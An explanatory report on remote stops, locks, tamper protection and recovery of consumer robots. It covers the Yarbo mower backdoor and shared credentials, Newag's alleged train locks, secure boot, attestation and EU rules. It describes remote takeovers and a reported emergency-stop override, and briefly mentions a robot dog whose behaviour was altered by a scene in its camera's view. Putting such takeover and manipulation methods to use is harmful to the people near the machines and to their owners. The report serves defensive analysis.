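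Letting a robot move to a safe place before it stops means relying on software that may itself be at fault. A fixed limit on that movement addresses most of this concern. The safety controller could allow ten more seconds or fifteen more metres, whichever comes first, and then stop the robot regardless of what the driving software has planned. That is enough to clear an eight-metre road, and it limits how far the robot can travel if the software is wrong. Supervisors also need two commands on their screens, one that stops the robot immediately, for when someone is under the wheels, and one that sends it to the nearest safe place first.

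## Who can misuse remote control and remote locks

Anyone who can remotely stop, steer or lock a robot that has left its site can do the same to one that is still there. For example, a remote stop works as well on a mower in its own garden as on one in the road.

To recover a lost robot, a remote operator must be able to command it without the consent of the person beside it, who may be a thief. The robot accepts the command because it comes with valid credentials, the passwords or digital keys that identify the sender. These credentials also work while the robot is on its authorised site, so anyone who has them or obtains a copy can command every robot they cover at any time.

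Making a robot accept remote commands only when it is outside its authorised area, to prevent misuse, could block a stop command when it is most needed. A robot that has drifted off its site without detecting it would reject the command.

The harm from misuse depends on the command. An unwanted stop is usually a nuisance, although the stalled taxis in Wuhan were more than a nuisance. A lock keeps the owner from using the machine for as long as someone else chooses. Remote steering is the most dangerous, because someone could drive a heavy machine into a person.

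### The Yarbo mowers, May 2026

Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, found that he could take control of Yarbo's tracked robots over the internet. The robots weigh about 200 pounds, cost around $5,000, and push or pull attachments for mowing, trimming, blowing leaves and clearing snow. Hollister (2026), in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, describes watching over video as Makris interrupted a robot mowing a field in upstate New York and turned it with an on-screen joystick.

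Hollister then checked the claims in person. He drove to a house in the Silicon Valley foothills and found a Yarbo exactly where Makris had said it was, and the owner confirmed that the Wi-Fi passwords Makris had extracted were real. At a second house, with the owner's permission, Makris took over the robot both while it was idle and while it was mowing. Hollister lay down in its path to see whether it would avoid him. It climbed onto his chest and pinned him until Makris, nearly 6,000 miles away, drove it off him. The blades were not spinning, and the robot was in reverse so that its tracks would reach him first.

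The number of robots at risk is less certain. Makris showed Hollister a map of about 5,400 in the United States and Europe and said he was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide. TechSpot also gives a total of around 11,000, but puts roughly 5,000 of them in the United States. Fox News cites Makris's report for a figure of about 6,000. The counts may come from different dates, or some may include only robots that were online. Nobody tested every machine, but the robots shared the same weaknesses, so a few successful takeovers are good evidence that the rest were vulnerable too.

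The public vulnerability records list three flaws in the same version of the robot's built-in software. *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes hidden remote access that owners could not switch off and that survived a factory reset. Its severity score is 7.2 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7414* (2026) reports that every robot had the same built-in administrator credentials, which owners could not change. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7415* (2026) reports that the robot did not check who was sending it control messages. The last two flaws each score 9.8. The scores rate each flaw separately, so they understate the combined risk, because hidden remote access is much more dangerous when the same credentials work on every robot.

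Makris also told Hollister that someone who had taken over a robot could remotely release its emergency stop after a person had pressed the red button. TechSpot reports the same, but neither it nor Hollister describes a demonstration. The only evidence is therefore Makris's word, though his other claims held up when Hollister checked them. If he is right, a remote command could bypass the reset that protects anyone with a hand under the machine.

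### What Yarbo promised and what anyone confirmed

Makris first contacted the company on 12 April, according to the timeline in *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) by AHA!, the group through which he disclosed the flaws. He could not find a security contact. Customer support described the remote access as a safe feature that engineers would use only to diagnose faults, and told him that "your Yarbo remains completely secure and under your exclusive control".

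He published on 7 May without waiting for a fix. This is unusual because publishing early also informs people who might attack the robots. He believed the company would not act without public pressure, and its responses support him. For more than three weeks, it had answered private warnings with reassurance. One day after publication, Yarbo (2026) posted a statement in which its co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann called the core findings accurate and admitted that the first response had not reflected their seriousness.

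Kohlmann said that the company had temporarily disabled the remote diagnostic connections and reset the shared passwords. He promised separate credentials for each robot, remote access only with the user's authorisation, and a record of who connected, when and why. But the company intended to keep remote access. Its spokespeople argued that without it, safety and connection problems would be harder to fix quickly when nobody could inspect a robot in person.

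Two days after making that argument, the company reversed its position. Hollister (2026), in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*, reports Kohlmann's pledge that remote access would be installed only if the owner chose it, probably as a temporary connection for a single session. This addresses the company's objection better than permanent access does, because a customer with a broken robot has good reason to agree to a session.

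Later in May, Yarbo (2026) reported that it had retired the old shared credentials for remote access but was still replacing others. In an undated second update, Yarbo said that each robot now had its own credentials and that users could command only robots they owned or had permission to use.

There is no outside confirmation that Yarbo's changes work. On 8 May Makris told The Verge (2026) that he had not yet been able to check whether he could still get in. Three days later Hollister wrote that Makris might be able to validate the changes, but neither of Yarbo's later updates mentions an independent test. Owners cannot easily check either, because the company is giving each robot a unique administrator password that it will not share with them. This is sensible protection against outsiders, but it means owners have to rely on the company's word.

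None of the company's three statements mentions the emergency stop. If the second update works as described, a stranger can no longer send the command that releases it. The command may still exist, and if it does, the owner's account or the company's server could presumably send it.

### Insiders

Yarbo's staff already had the remote access that Makris, an outsider, had to discover. According to TechSpot, this access let engineers receive data and GPS coordinates from every connected robot running recent software. The accounts contain no accusation that an employee abused it, but a support worker with a grudge, or a former one whose password still worked, could have done, without any research, much of what Makris did.

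Insiders are harder to guard against than outsiders because their jobs require access. The company can limit a support worker's access to one customer's robot for one repair. It also has to remove access on the day someone leaves, an administrative task that small companies easily neglect. The risk is greater with a humanoid that staff routinely operate by headset, because the worker already controls the arms of a robot inside someone's home.

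### A manufacturer's lock on Polish trains

The best-documented dispute over a manufacturer's lock concerns trains, but the alleged lock worked much like a geofence on a robot. Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-western Poland, owned eleven electric trains from the Polish manufacturer Newag. In 2021 it hired an independent workshop, SPS, to overhaul them, a job Newag had also bid for. By April 2022, according to the chronology in Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), SPS could not get the trains to start.

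SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish security research group, to find out why. They concluded that the trains' software contained deliberate locks. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* describes the first version as a timer that immobilised a train after it stood unused for ten days. A later version waited 21 days and checked whether the train was near a known workshop. Woźniak's *Newag admits* adds that another train locked itself on fixed dates, from 21 November to 1 December and from 21 December to 1 January. The first period matched a planned overhaul at an independent yard.

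If the researchers are right, someone drew zones around rival workshops, hid them from the trains' owners, and linked them to an immobiliser. iFixit reports that trains from one batch switched themselves off while passing through Mińsk Mazowiecki station, leaving passengers stranded. A repair firm with that town in its name was the third bidder for the 2021 contract, so a badly drawn zone meant for its workshop may have reached the railway line.

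Newag denies all of this and says it never introduced anything intended to cause breakdowns or to prevent competitors from servicing its trains. It blames SPS for taking on work without the necessary software licence, and argues that unauthorised interference with control systems endangers passengers. It adds that maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and that breakdowns damage its reputation. It also says that Poland's competition authority declined to open a case in 2022 because the authority considered the complaint a civil matter.

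The safety argument is reasonable, because a workshop that changes a passenger train's software without testing could cause an accident. The researchers accepted that limit. They unlocked trains by changing stored settings, and left locked any train that needed a change to the program itself, which would have had to be certified again. The 5% figure is less persuasive because it measures how much Newag earns from maintenance while rivals compete for the work, not how much it could earn if their overhauls kept failing. iFixit puts the market for servicing these trains at about $40 million a year.

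The evidence that the locks existed is strong. Poland's digital ministry told parliament that the national cyber-incident team judged Dragon Sector's technical reports credible. Circumstantial evidence suggests that the manufacturer, Newag, installed them. Two trains that had never reached SPS locked with the same symptoms. Newag repaired them without revealing what it had fixed, and the researchers afterwards found that the timer had been changed from 10 to 21 days. Newag has suggested that hackers altered the software, but it states in its own lawsuit that the researchers installed no modified software. Much of this account comes from the researchers, whom Newag is suing, and from iFixit, which campaigns for the right to repair.

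Newag has brought two cases against SPS and individual researchers. The Warsaw case, first heard on 28 August 2024, claims 6,453,000 złoty for copyright infringement and unfair competition. The Gdańsk case claims 5,100,000 złoty for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights. The claims total just over $3 million. Both cases were still pending in July 2025, when iFixit reported that three more trains had locked the month before and that Newag at first refused to release them. In *We've not been trained for this*, Kowalczyk, q3k and Stepniewicz (2024) count six official investigations, two of them criminal. They also report that operators had paid Newag more than 20,000 euros to unlock a single train, which took ten minutes.

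### Why a repair looks like a theft

An anti-theft lock could reasonably use the same conditions that the researchers found in the trains. A stolen robot sits unused in an unfamiliar building for weeks, but so does a robot that its owner has sent to an independent repairer, so software that locks a robot based on location and idle time will lock both.

Repairs are also likely to be more common than thefts. Suppose that thieves steal 1% of a fleet of 11,000 mowers in a year and that owners send 10% to independent workshops. An automatic lock that catches every such case would immobilise 110 stolen mowers and 1,100 mowers in for repair, so about 91% of its locks would lock out honest owners. These rates are invented, but most locks would still affect honest owners whenever repairs greatly outnumber thefts. A lock that waits for the owner to report a theft avoids nearly all of these errors,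 but it takes effect later.

Theft is the clearest case for a remote lock. The owner knows the machine is gone, asks for the lock, and can prove ownership. If the machine is parked in a thief's shed, locking it puts nobody in danger and removes most of its resale value. The lock is hard to defend if the machine is moving through traffic, if someone other than the owner decides to use the lock, or if the owner never knew the lock existed.

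A tracker or lock is of little use against theft if a thief can remove it with a factory reset, so it has to survive one. But Yarbo's remote access was so objectionable partly because it survived resets, and owners had no off switch that worked through an account or a key kept away from the robot. With such a switch, a tracker or lock can survive a reset and the owner can still turn it off, while someone who has only the robot cannot.

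### Lenders and governments

If a household buys a $20,000 humanoid on credit and stops paying, the lender can immobilise it remotely for almost nothing, whereas sending someone to collect it takes time and may lead to a confrontation. The low cost is also dangerous, because a lender will send a collector only after some thought, but its software can lock a robot automatically on the morning after a missed payment, even if the bank made a mistake or the payment is merely late.

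A remote lock can also put pressure on the borrower that is out of proportion to the debt. Someone who depends on a robot to fetch things from the floor or carry laundry upstairs may pay a disputed charge just to get it moving again. Immobilising a robot mid-task adds a physical risk. A lender could protect its loan nearly as well by giving several days' notice and then locking the robot on its charger.

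Governments can control robots through the manufacturer. California's emergency geofencing rule already allows officials to order driverless cars out of an area, and Boston's standards ask delivery companies to be able to lock down their robots. Both powers have good uses, but once a company can stop every robot in a district, an official can also order it to clear them from a street for an illegitimate reason. The company may have no right to refuse or even to tell the owners.

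The government that misuses the access could be a foreign one. Hollister reports that Yarbo presents itself as a New York company but is another name for Hanyang Tech, which is based in Shenzhen. American or Chinese authorities might pressure the people who control the robots, and the same would be true of an American manufacturer with customers in China. Nothing in the Yarbo case shows that a government used the access, and carelessness is enough to explain the flaws. But owners are exposed whatever the motive, because a shared password created for the support desk's convenience would work equally well for an intelligence agency.

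### Separate credentials and a stop on the machine

Giving each robot its own credentials is the most direct remedy for what went wrong at Yarbo. Suppose each of 11,000 robots has a one-in-10,000 chance a year that someone extracts its credentials. If all the robots share the same credentials, there is a 67% chance that someone obtains them that year and exposes every robot, so the expected number of exposed robots is about 7,300. With separate credentials, the expected number is 1.1.

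Giving each robot its own credentials protects the fleet if one robot's credentials are stolen, but not if someone takes control of the server that issues them. It also doesn't restrain staff who have legitimate access to the server, or a manufacturer that builds a lock into the software. It would have made no difference in the Newag case. It makes genuine recoveries only slightly harder. The recovery team needs an accurate list of serial numbers to match credentials to robots, and a robot whose number has been misread will not respond to the team's commands until someone finds the mistake.

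A stop button that no remote command can override is the last protection for a person beside the robot. The button should physically open the motor circuit without going through software, and only a person at the robot should be able to release it. This would have made Makris's reported override impossible, but Hollister, who was pinned under the robot, might not have been able to reach the button. Large outdoor robots should therefore also stop when they touch something, without relying on software that a remote user can change.

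A local stop button can considerably delay a recovery. If a passer-by presses it on a delivery robot halfway across a road, the company cannot drive the robot clear and has to send someone, whereas a supervisor with a remote override could move it in seconds. The hand-operated brake release that recovery crews need anyway is a reasonable compromise, since people could then push the robot to the kerb while the motors stay off. The button should also leave the radio and position receiver running. Otherwise a thief can press it and carry away a robot that no longer transmits its position.

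A robot's owner needs a local release that can override a remote lock. A railway with a physical key that cancelled any immobilisation could have put its trains back into service without paying for an unlock or hiring researchers. The owner has to keep the key in an office or a safe, because a thief who finds it in the robot's battery compartment can also cancel the lock.

### Approval, expiry, logs and appeal

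Requiring two people to approve a command mainly restrains insiders. Suppose that 50 employees can each command any robot, and that each has a 1% chance of abusing this power in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 39%. If every command needs two people, the chance that at least two of the 50 are willing to abuse it is about 9%, and they would also have to find each other. The benefit disappears if the second person approves everything without looking.

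Requiring two approvers from the same company offers no protection against the company's own policy. If Newag's management had wanted the alleged locks, it could easily have got a second signature from inside Newag. For a manufacturer's or lender's lock, the second approval has to come from outside the company, ideally from the owner, or from a court when the owner is a party to the dispute.

Waiting for approval is also dangerous when a robot is moving. At 1.7 metres a second, a robot covers 306 metres during a three-minute wait, far enough to reach a main road. The delay matters much less for a stolen robot in the back of a van. One supervisor should therefore be able to stop one robot immediately, but immobilising a robot, driving it remotely or commanding a whole fleet should need two people.

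The fleet rule can delay an emergency stop. If a bad software update sends 3,000 robots towards the kerb and a single supervisor can stop only one every ten seconds, stopping them all takes more than eight hours. A company that adopts the rule therefore needs a second approver on duty whenever its robots are out.

Time limits work well for remote access but less well for locks. Under Yarbo's promised arrangement, a support connection would end with the session, so an outsider who later stole the connection details would gain nothing. The date-based lock on the Polish train released after about ten days, but the railway could not use the train in the meantime, and the lock engaged again in December.

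A lock that expires automatically can also give a thief a working robot. Stolen robots may turn up months later, so a thief could wait for a one-week lock to expire. The time limit should depend on who set the lock. An owner's lock on a stolen robot can last until the owner releases it. A lock set by a lender, a manufacturer or an official should expire within days unless someone outside that organisation renews it.

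A log that the owner can read would have helped in both cases. Yarbo's customers could have seen that someone had connected to their robots, as long as an intruder with full control could not erase the entry. Keeping a copy of the log away from the robot makes erasing it harder. If a log on the trains had recorded that the software immobilised a train because of its location, the owner could have learned the cause in minutes instead of needing outside researchers to find it.

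But a manufacturer that hides a lock can also leave it out of the log. Woźniak reports that the trains' displays did show copyright warnings, apparently when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days, and that Newag's spokesperson said the company did not know what triggered them because it was not the author. To trust such a log, an owner needs an independent examiner to compare the program with what it records, and signed software to show that the examined program is the one running. In a recovery, the log should go to the owner's account and not appear on the robot's screen, where a thief could see that the robot was still reporting its position.

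Appeal matters most when the other safeguards have failed and an honest owner's machine has been locked. The courts are too slow to be the only route. SPS could not start the trains in spring 2022, and the first hearing in Warsaw, in a case that the manufacturer had brought, came more than two years later. Owners need someone independent of the party that set the lock who can order its release within a day or two, before any dispute about money or licences is settled.

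A thief can also appeal, perhaps by posing as someone who bought the robot second-hand. Releasing the robot on request would defeat the lock, so the reviewer has to check a receipt or a transfer of the owner's account before deciding. If a theft report conflicts with a proof of purchase, the robot should stay locked while the reviewer contacts both people, which will sometimes leave an honest buyer without a robot for a few days. If the dispute is with a lender or manufacturer and the robot is still in its owner's home, it is unlikely to go missing, so the reviewer can release it before the dispute is settled.

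## Making the controls hard to tamper with

Time limits, logs and second approvals restrain remote commands only while the robot runs the software that enforces them. Someone who can alter that software, or a part it depends on, can remove all these safeguards at once. Engineers use four kinds of protection against this.

Tamper resistance makes interference slow and expensive. A mower's manufacturer might embed the safety controller in hard resin, so that anyone trying to reach its circuits would probably destroy them. Tamper evidence shows afterwards that someone has interfered. A numbered seal across a delivery robot's service hatch, for example, tears when someone opens the hatch. Tamper detection registers interference as it happens. A switch under a robot vacuum's cover can send the owner an alert when the cover comes off. Tamper response makes the device react to interference. A humanoid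 might kneel, lock its joints and erase its identity key when someone opens its casing.

A torn seal reveals tampering only if someone inspects it. A tamper response works without an inspector, but it can go off by mistake. If knocks and falls trip each robot's switch once every 20 years on average, a fleet of 3,000 will have 150 false alarms a year. If the response permanently erased the key, the company would have to collect and repair 150 robots a year that nobody had tampered with. It is usually better to lock the robot until a person has checked it.

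### What needs protection

Interference with any of seven parts can let a robot leave its site or make it harder to recover.

| Part | What goes wrong if someone alters or removes it | Useful protection |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary file | The robot keeps to the wrong boundary | A signature and a version number |
| Position sensors | The software calculates the distance to the boundary from a false position | A second sensor of a different kind |
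| Safety controller | Nothing stops the motors when the driving software fails | Separate, sealed hardware |
| Software | Any rule written in it may no longer apply | Secure boot and signed updates |
| Identity key | Another device can pose as the robot | A chip that never releases the key |
| Radio | The supervisor can neither see nor stop the robot | A lost-link timer |
| Power supply | The robot stops, and so does its alarm | A small backup battery for the alarm |

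The boundary file is easy to overlook. Owners have to change it whenever they move a flower bed, so the manufacturer can't lock it at the factory along with the software. A mower can pass every software check while following a boundary that someone has moved into the road. One remedy is for the mower to accept a new boundary only if it has the owner's digital signature and a higher version number than the last. The version number prevents someone from reinstating an old file whose signature is still valid.

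### Secure boot and signed updates

Secure boot checks a robot's software every time the robot starts. The manufacturer signs each program, much as a dispatch centre could sign a geofencing message, and the robot checks the signatures:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a short program that the factory stored permanently, along with the manufacturer's public key.
2. This program computes a hash of the next program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
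3. It checks the manufacturer's signature against that hash and, if they match, starts the next program.
4. Each program checks the one after it in the same way, until the driving software is running.
5. If a check fails, the robot keeps its brakes on and starts only a small repair program.

A successful start proves that whoever holds the matching secret key approved these programs and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the programs are safe. Yarbo's hidden remote access was part of the company's own software, so secure boot would have let it run. The check also happens only at startup, so if a mower has been on for three weeks, its programs were last checked three weeks ago.

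Signed updates extend the same protection to new software. The robot checks the signature, confirms that the update is for its model, and rejects any version older than the one it has. It then writes the update to spare storage and restarts, so it can return to the previous version if the new one fails. The version check is needed because an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature. But the check also stops an owner from going back to an earlier version when an update removes a feature they paid for.

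A valid signature shows who released an update, but the update may still contain something the owner wouldn't want. If Newag wrote locks into its trains' software, as the researchers concluded, it could have signed that code like any other.

Signatures also depend on mathematics that may become easier to break. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports a December warning from the US National Security Agency that discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems. It is not yet public whether these discoveries affect the signatures that robots use. A robot whose first program and public key are permanent may be unable to switch to a stronger signature method, so manufacturers would be wise to build in a second method.

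### Hardware-held keys and remote attestation

A robot also needs a secret key to prove its identity. If the key is in ordinary storage, anyone who copies the storage can use another device to impersonate the robot. A security chip prevents this by generating the key internally and never releasing it. When the robot connects, the company's server sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature. The number is different each time, so a signature recorded from an earlier connection won't work.

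Some evidence suggests that tying secrets to hardware works. Mayoral-Vilches's *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) examines the Unitree G1, which is protected by two layers of encryption. The researchers recovered the fixed key to one layer. The other layer, which is bound to the robot's hardware, withstood more than 500 attempts to break it, though a better-funded team might still succeed.

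A correct answer from the chip proves that the chip took part, but not that it is still in the same robot or that the robot is entitled to whatever it requests. Shark's robot vacuums each had a digital certificate, a signed proof of identity. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) reports that an attacker could use one vacuum's certificate to command others in the same cloud region. Separate credentials therefore protect a fleet only if the server also limits what each one may do.

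Remote attestation lets a server check which software a distant robot has started:

1. As the robot starts, it records the hash of each program in the security chip. The chip can add to this record but cannot erase it before the next restart.
2. The server sends a random number.
3. The chip signs the record together with the number.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved versions.
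5. If they differ, the server can alert someone or withhold the robot's next job.

Attestation proves what software the robot started with, provided that the chip is sound. It does not show whether an intruder has changed the software since, whether the boundary file is right, or where the robot is, so a stolen robot can still pass. It also cannot detect a misleading scene. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a 2026 demonstration in which a robot dog's behaviour changed because of what was in its camera's view.

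The chip may have flaws of its own. Anthropic's researchers used Claude models to find one in Caliptra, an open-source security chip design, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The developers have patched the flaw, but a patch to the design may not reach chips already in products.

### A robot in its owner's hands

A company can keep a server in a locked room, log every visitor and limit password guesses. Someone who wants to open a robot in a garage has plenty of time and privacy, and can buy a second robot to practise on. That person may be the owner, who often has the right to open it.

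Tamper resistance can therefore only raise the cost of interference. If extracting a key takes $50,000 of laboratory work and 11,000 mowers share that key, the work costs less than $5 for each mower exposed. If every mower has its own key, a thief must spend the same $50,000 to unlock one $5,000 mower.

A manufacturer may also be unable to stop a robot that runs its AI model locally. If the model, the map and the motor controls are all on board, the robot can carry on offline, whereas a robot whose model runs on the company's servers stops working when the company closes the account. Running the model locally is still usually safer, since a humanoid can't rely on a distant server for its balance.

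The manufacturer could require each robot to renew its permission to operate every 30 days and have the safety controller enforce the deadline. A stolen robot would then stop within 30 days unless someone had altered the controller. But if the manufacturer went bankrupt and its server shut down, every robot it had sold would also stop. Letting the owner renew the permission with a key kept away from the robot would avoid this, though the manufacturer would give up its control over the owner.

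### What researchers found in robots on sale

Many commercial robots have lacked basic protections. In *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, Cerrudo and Apa (2017), of the security company IOActive, reported nearly 50 flaws in home, business and industrial robots and control software from six manufacturers. They did not have all the robots, so they studied mainly apps and built-in software. Most of the robots did not properly check who was installing programs or updating the operating system.

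The manufacturers were slow to respond. IOActive contacted them in January 2017, but by August Apa had seen little sign of fixes, according to Fortune's *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017). SoftBank, which made two of the robots, had promised patches but released none. The same article reports that IOActive could remotely disable key safety features on Universal Robots' industrial arms, which work beside people without a cage. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports that four of the six companies replied. Two promised fixes that never came, and one flaw took more than a year to patch.

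Manufacturers have repeated the same mistakes in newer products. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used an AI security tool, with human oversight, to examine a Hookii mower, a Hypershell walking exoskeleton and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. They found 38 flaws in about seven hours and rated 30 of them critical or high severity. The tool gained full control of the mower's computer, which also stored the boundary coordinates and mowing zones. Credentials shared across the fleet gave access to 267 connected mowers.

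The window cleaner accepted new software without checking a signature. IOActive also reports that the exoskeleton protected its updates only with a checksum, which can detect accidental errors but which anyone can recalculate after a deliberate change. When the team contacted the manufacturers, Hypershell replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports.

Three robots are a small sample, and the team assigned the severity ratings itself. Several members work for Alias Robotics, which develops the AI tool and a robot security product, so they benefit from alarming results. But whether a product accepts unsigned updates is a matter of fact, and the flaw is no less serious because the people reporting it sell a remedy.

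Of five other companies whose robots had publicly reported flaws in 2026, all but Ghost Robotics issued fixes, with varying speed and clarity:

- DJI issued automatic patches for its Romo vacuums after a flaw exposed live camera feeds, microphone audio and home maps on thousands of devices, as Tatar (2026), in *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access*, reports.
- SharkNinja corrected its certificate permissions on 20 July, about four months after the researcher's report. It made the change on its cloud service, so owners had nothing to install. The researcher had tested only two vacuums, both his own, but about 674,000 in one region gave a reply linked to the affected feature.
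- Unitree closed a gap in its cloud service's ownership check in July, before Olivier Laflamme published two ways of taking full control of the computer that moves the G1 EDU humanoid. In late August The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not verify which software version fixed the robot itself. A release on 1 September reportedly does, although Laflamme has not checked it.
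- Owners of two Eufy vacuums first got the wrong version numbers. According to 日本時事新聞's *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA initially advised version 1.6.4 or later for both models, then changed this to 1.4.6 or later for one and 3.1.36 for the other. An owner of the second model with, say, version 2.0 would have met the first advice and still had the flaw.
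- Ghost Robotics had no reported fix for three serious flaws in its Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces. One of them exposed the steering and the emergency stop to anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi.

Hackers with ties to the DEF CON conference, who call themselves the Robotic Hacking Community, opened a database of robot security flaws in December. Its first analysis, summarised by Modern Robotics & A.I., found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of 255 robot-specific records (50%), compared with 90% of records for AI software. Of 1,134 records covering robots, drones and their AI software, 897 described flaws that someone could exploit over a network or from nearby, and only eight described flaws that required touching the hardware.

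These figures suggest that manufacturers should secure their radios and cloud services before paying for resin and seals. They don't measure how common physical tampering is, because thieves who open stolen mowers don't report what they did. A robot with no disclosed flaws isn't necessarily secure. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, finds one such platform that also has no published independent audit.

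### Repair, inspection and privacy

Locked software mainly protects people other than the owner. An owner who is tired of needless stops may want to shorten a robot mower's safety margin or disable a contact sensor, and neither a later buyer nor a neighbour whose garden the mower enters would know. Manufacturers can fairly complain if the public blames them for an injury caused by someone else's modification. Locked software also makes an anti-theft lock harder to remove.

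An owner's first argument for access to the software is repair. A robot's motors may keep working long after the manufacturer stops supporting them, and an independent workshop may be unable to fit a replacement part without that access. As the Polish railway found, an owner can lose the use of a machine that only the manufacturer can release.

Locks can also prevent owners from seeing what their robots do. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1 sent sensor and status data to remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. They inspected the robot by partly breaking its encryption, and considered its security architecture the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. The Hookii mower sent its location every 30 seconds. It also had a mobile data connection that owners could not switch off through any documented setting,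 so blocking the mower on the home Wi-Fi would not have kept its data private. However, a connection that a thief can't switch off could help an owner recover a stolen mower.

Much of this conflict is avoidable, because a signature controls who can change a program without restricting who can read it. A manufacturer could publish its software and list all the data the robot sends, while the robot still accepted only signed versions. Publication would also help people looking for flaws to exploit, but secrecy offers little protection, since an AI tool that started with little more than the products' names found 38 flaws in a day's work. Owners could use attestation themselves to confirm that their robot runs the version an independent examiner has read.

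Publishing a robot's software lets its owner read the program but not necessarily change it. An owner who can't change it can't add a missing feature or keep the robot working after the manufacturer closes.

### Locking only the safety controller

A narrower lock would cover only the safety controller, so the owner could still replace everything else, including the driving software, the app and the battery. The controller would limit the speed, stop the blades when the mower tips, stop the wheels on contact and enforce the lost-link timer. Since these functions need no camera or microphone, locking them would hide very little from the owner.

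Enforcing a boundary this way is harder, because the controller needs the robot's position. If the open computer supplies the position, the locked controller can only check the figure it receives. A second satellite receiver, connected directly to the controller, would help, but a radio that measures the distance to the charger is a cheaper backup. On a lawn 20 metres long and 10 metres wide, with the charger in a corner, no point is more than 22.4 metres away, so the controller could stop the mower at 25 metres. This would keep a mower with altered software from reaching the next street, though it would not protect the flower bed.

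The arrangement suits mowers and delivery robots, whose main dangers are speed, weight and blades. It suits a humanoid less well, because a humanoid can carry boiling water to the wrong place while staying within its speed limit. A humanoid's balance software is also too complex for a small controller, yet a bad change to it could make the robot fall on someone. A manufacturer would have to lock more of a humanoid, and should therefore tell the owner more about what the locked part does.

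How strict tamper protection should be also depends on where the robot works. On private land, tamper evidence may be enough, with the robot recording each modification so that a buyer or insurer can see it. A city that allows robots on its pavements could reasonably require attestation that they run approved software.

### What European law requires

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, headed "Protection against corruption", requires both tamper resistance and tamper evidence. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical to meeting the safety requirements and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The same protection applies to hardware that gives access to critical software. The machine must be able to show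 at any time, in an easily accessible form, which software it needs to operate safely.

The machine must also collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software, so authorised repairs leave a trace as well as attacks. Section 1.2.1 requires a log of interventions and safety software versions to remain available for five years after each upload. The log is only for demonstrating compliance to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, and an owner in the Polish railway's position has no right under this section to read it.

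Section 1.2.1 also bars operators from changing settings if this could create a hazardous situation, which supports locking the safety controller. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the control system must not cause actions beyond the "defined task and movement space". Other clauses help repairers by requiring automated machines to have a connection for diagnostic equipment, and instructions to include the drawings and explanations needed for maintenance and repair.

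EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirmed in August that these rules apply from 20 January 2027. The law firm Baker McKenzie says machines placed on the EU market before then come under the 2006 directive. The compliance consultancy IBF Solutions reports that industry groups asked to postpone section 1.1.9 and the logging rule to 11 December 2027, partly because a supporting technical standard was late. Manufacturers may therefore have to meet the requirement before there is an agreed way to show that they do.

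The regulation excludes many household appliances, probably including robot vacuums. A mower is more likely to count as machinery, and there are arguments both ways for a humanoid that does housework. The Cyber Resilience Act fills much of this gap. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*, it covers products with digital elements that connect to another device or network, and aims to ensure that they are designed, developed and maintained with appropriate cybersecurity.

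Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. But since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadline as 24 hours. A flaw that only a researcher has demonstrated does not count as actively exploited, so the reporting duty alone would not have made Hypershell act on the report it declined.

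The reporting duty covers robots regardless of when they were sold, and it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the rest of the Act will generally apply to robots sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The firm adds that the duty to handle vulnerabilities lasts only for the support period. A manufacturer may therefore have to tell the authorities that intruders are exploiting a flaw in an old mower without having to fix it, and an owner with no access to the software could not fix it either.

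## Finding, identifying and retrieving a robot

A robot with sealed hardware and signed software can still go missing. Anyone looking for it has to establish its identity (which robot it is and who owns it), its location, and its custody (who has it and whether they may lawfully keep it). Any one of these can be in doubt even when the other two are clear.

In March 2026, police in Macau had a humanoid robot in their custody, but they had to know whose it was before they could properly return it. Mok's *Robot ‘arrested’ after elderly woman startled and sent to hospital in Macau* describes a woman who looked up from her phone, found the robot standing behind her, and went to hospital after the fright. Police led the robot away. It was a Unitree G1 that a local education centre was testing, and according to NDTV, the centre said the robot had only been waiting for her to clear the way. The officers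 warned its operator, a 50-year-old man, and gave the robot back to him.

### What a last known position is worth

A tracked robot regularly sends its company's server its number, its estimated position, the time of that estimate and usually its battery level. The server stores the newest message, and the owner's app shows the position as a dot on a map. If the messages stop, the dot stays where it was, so the app should also show how old the position is. Otherwise the owner may send someone to a place the robot left an hour ago.

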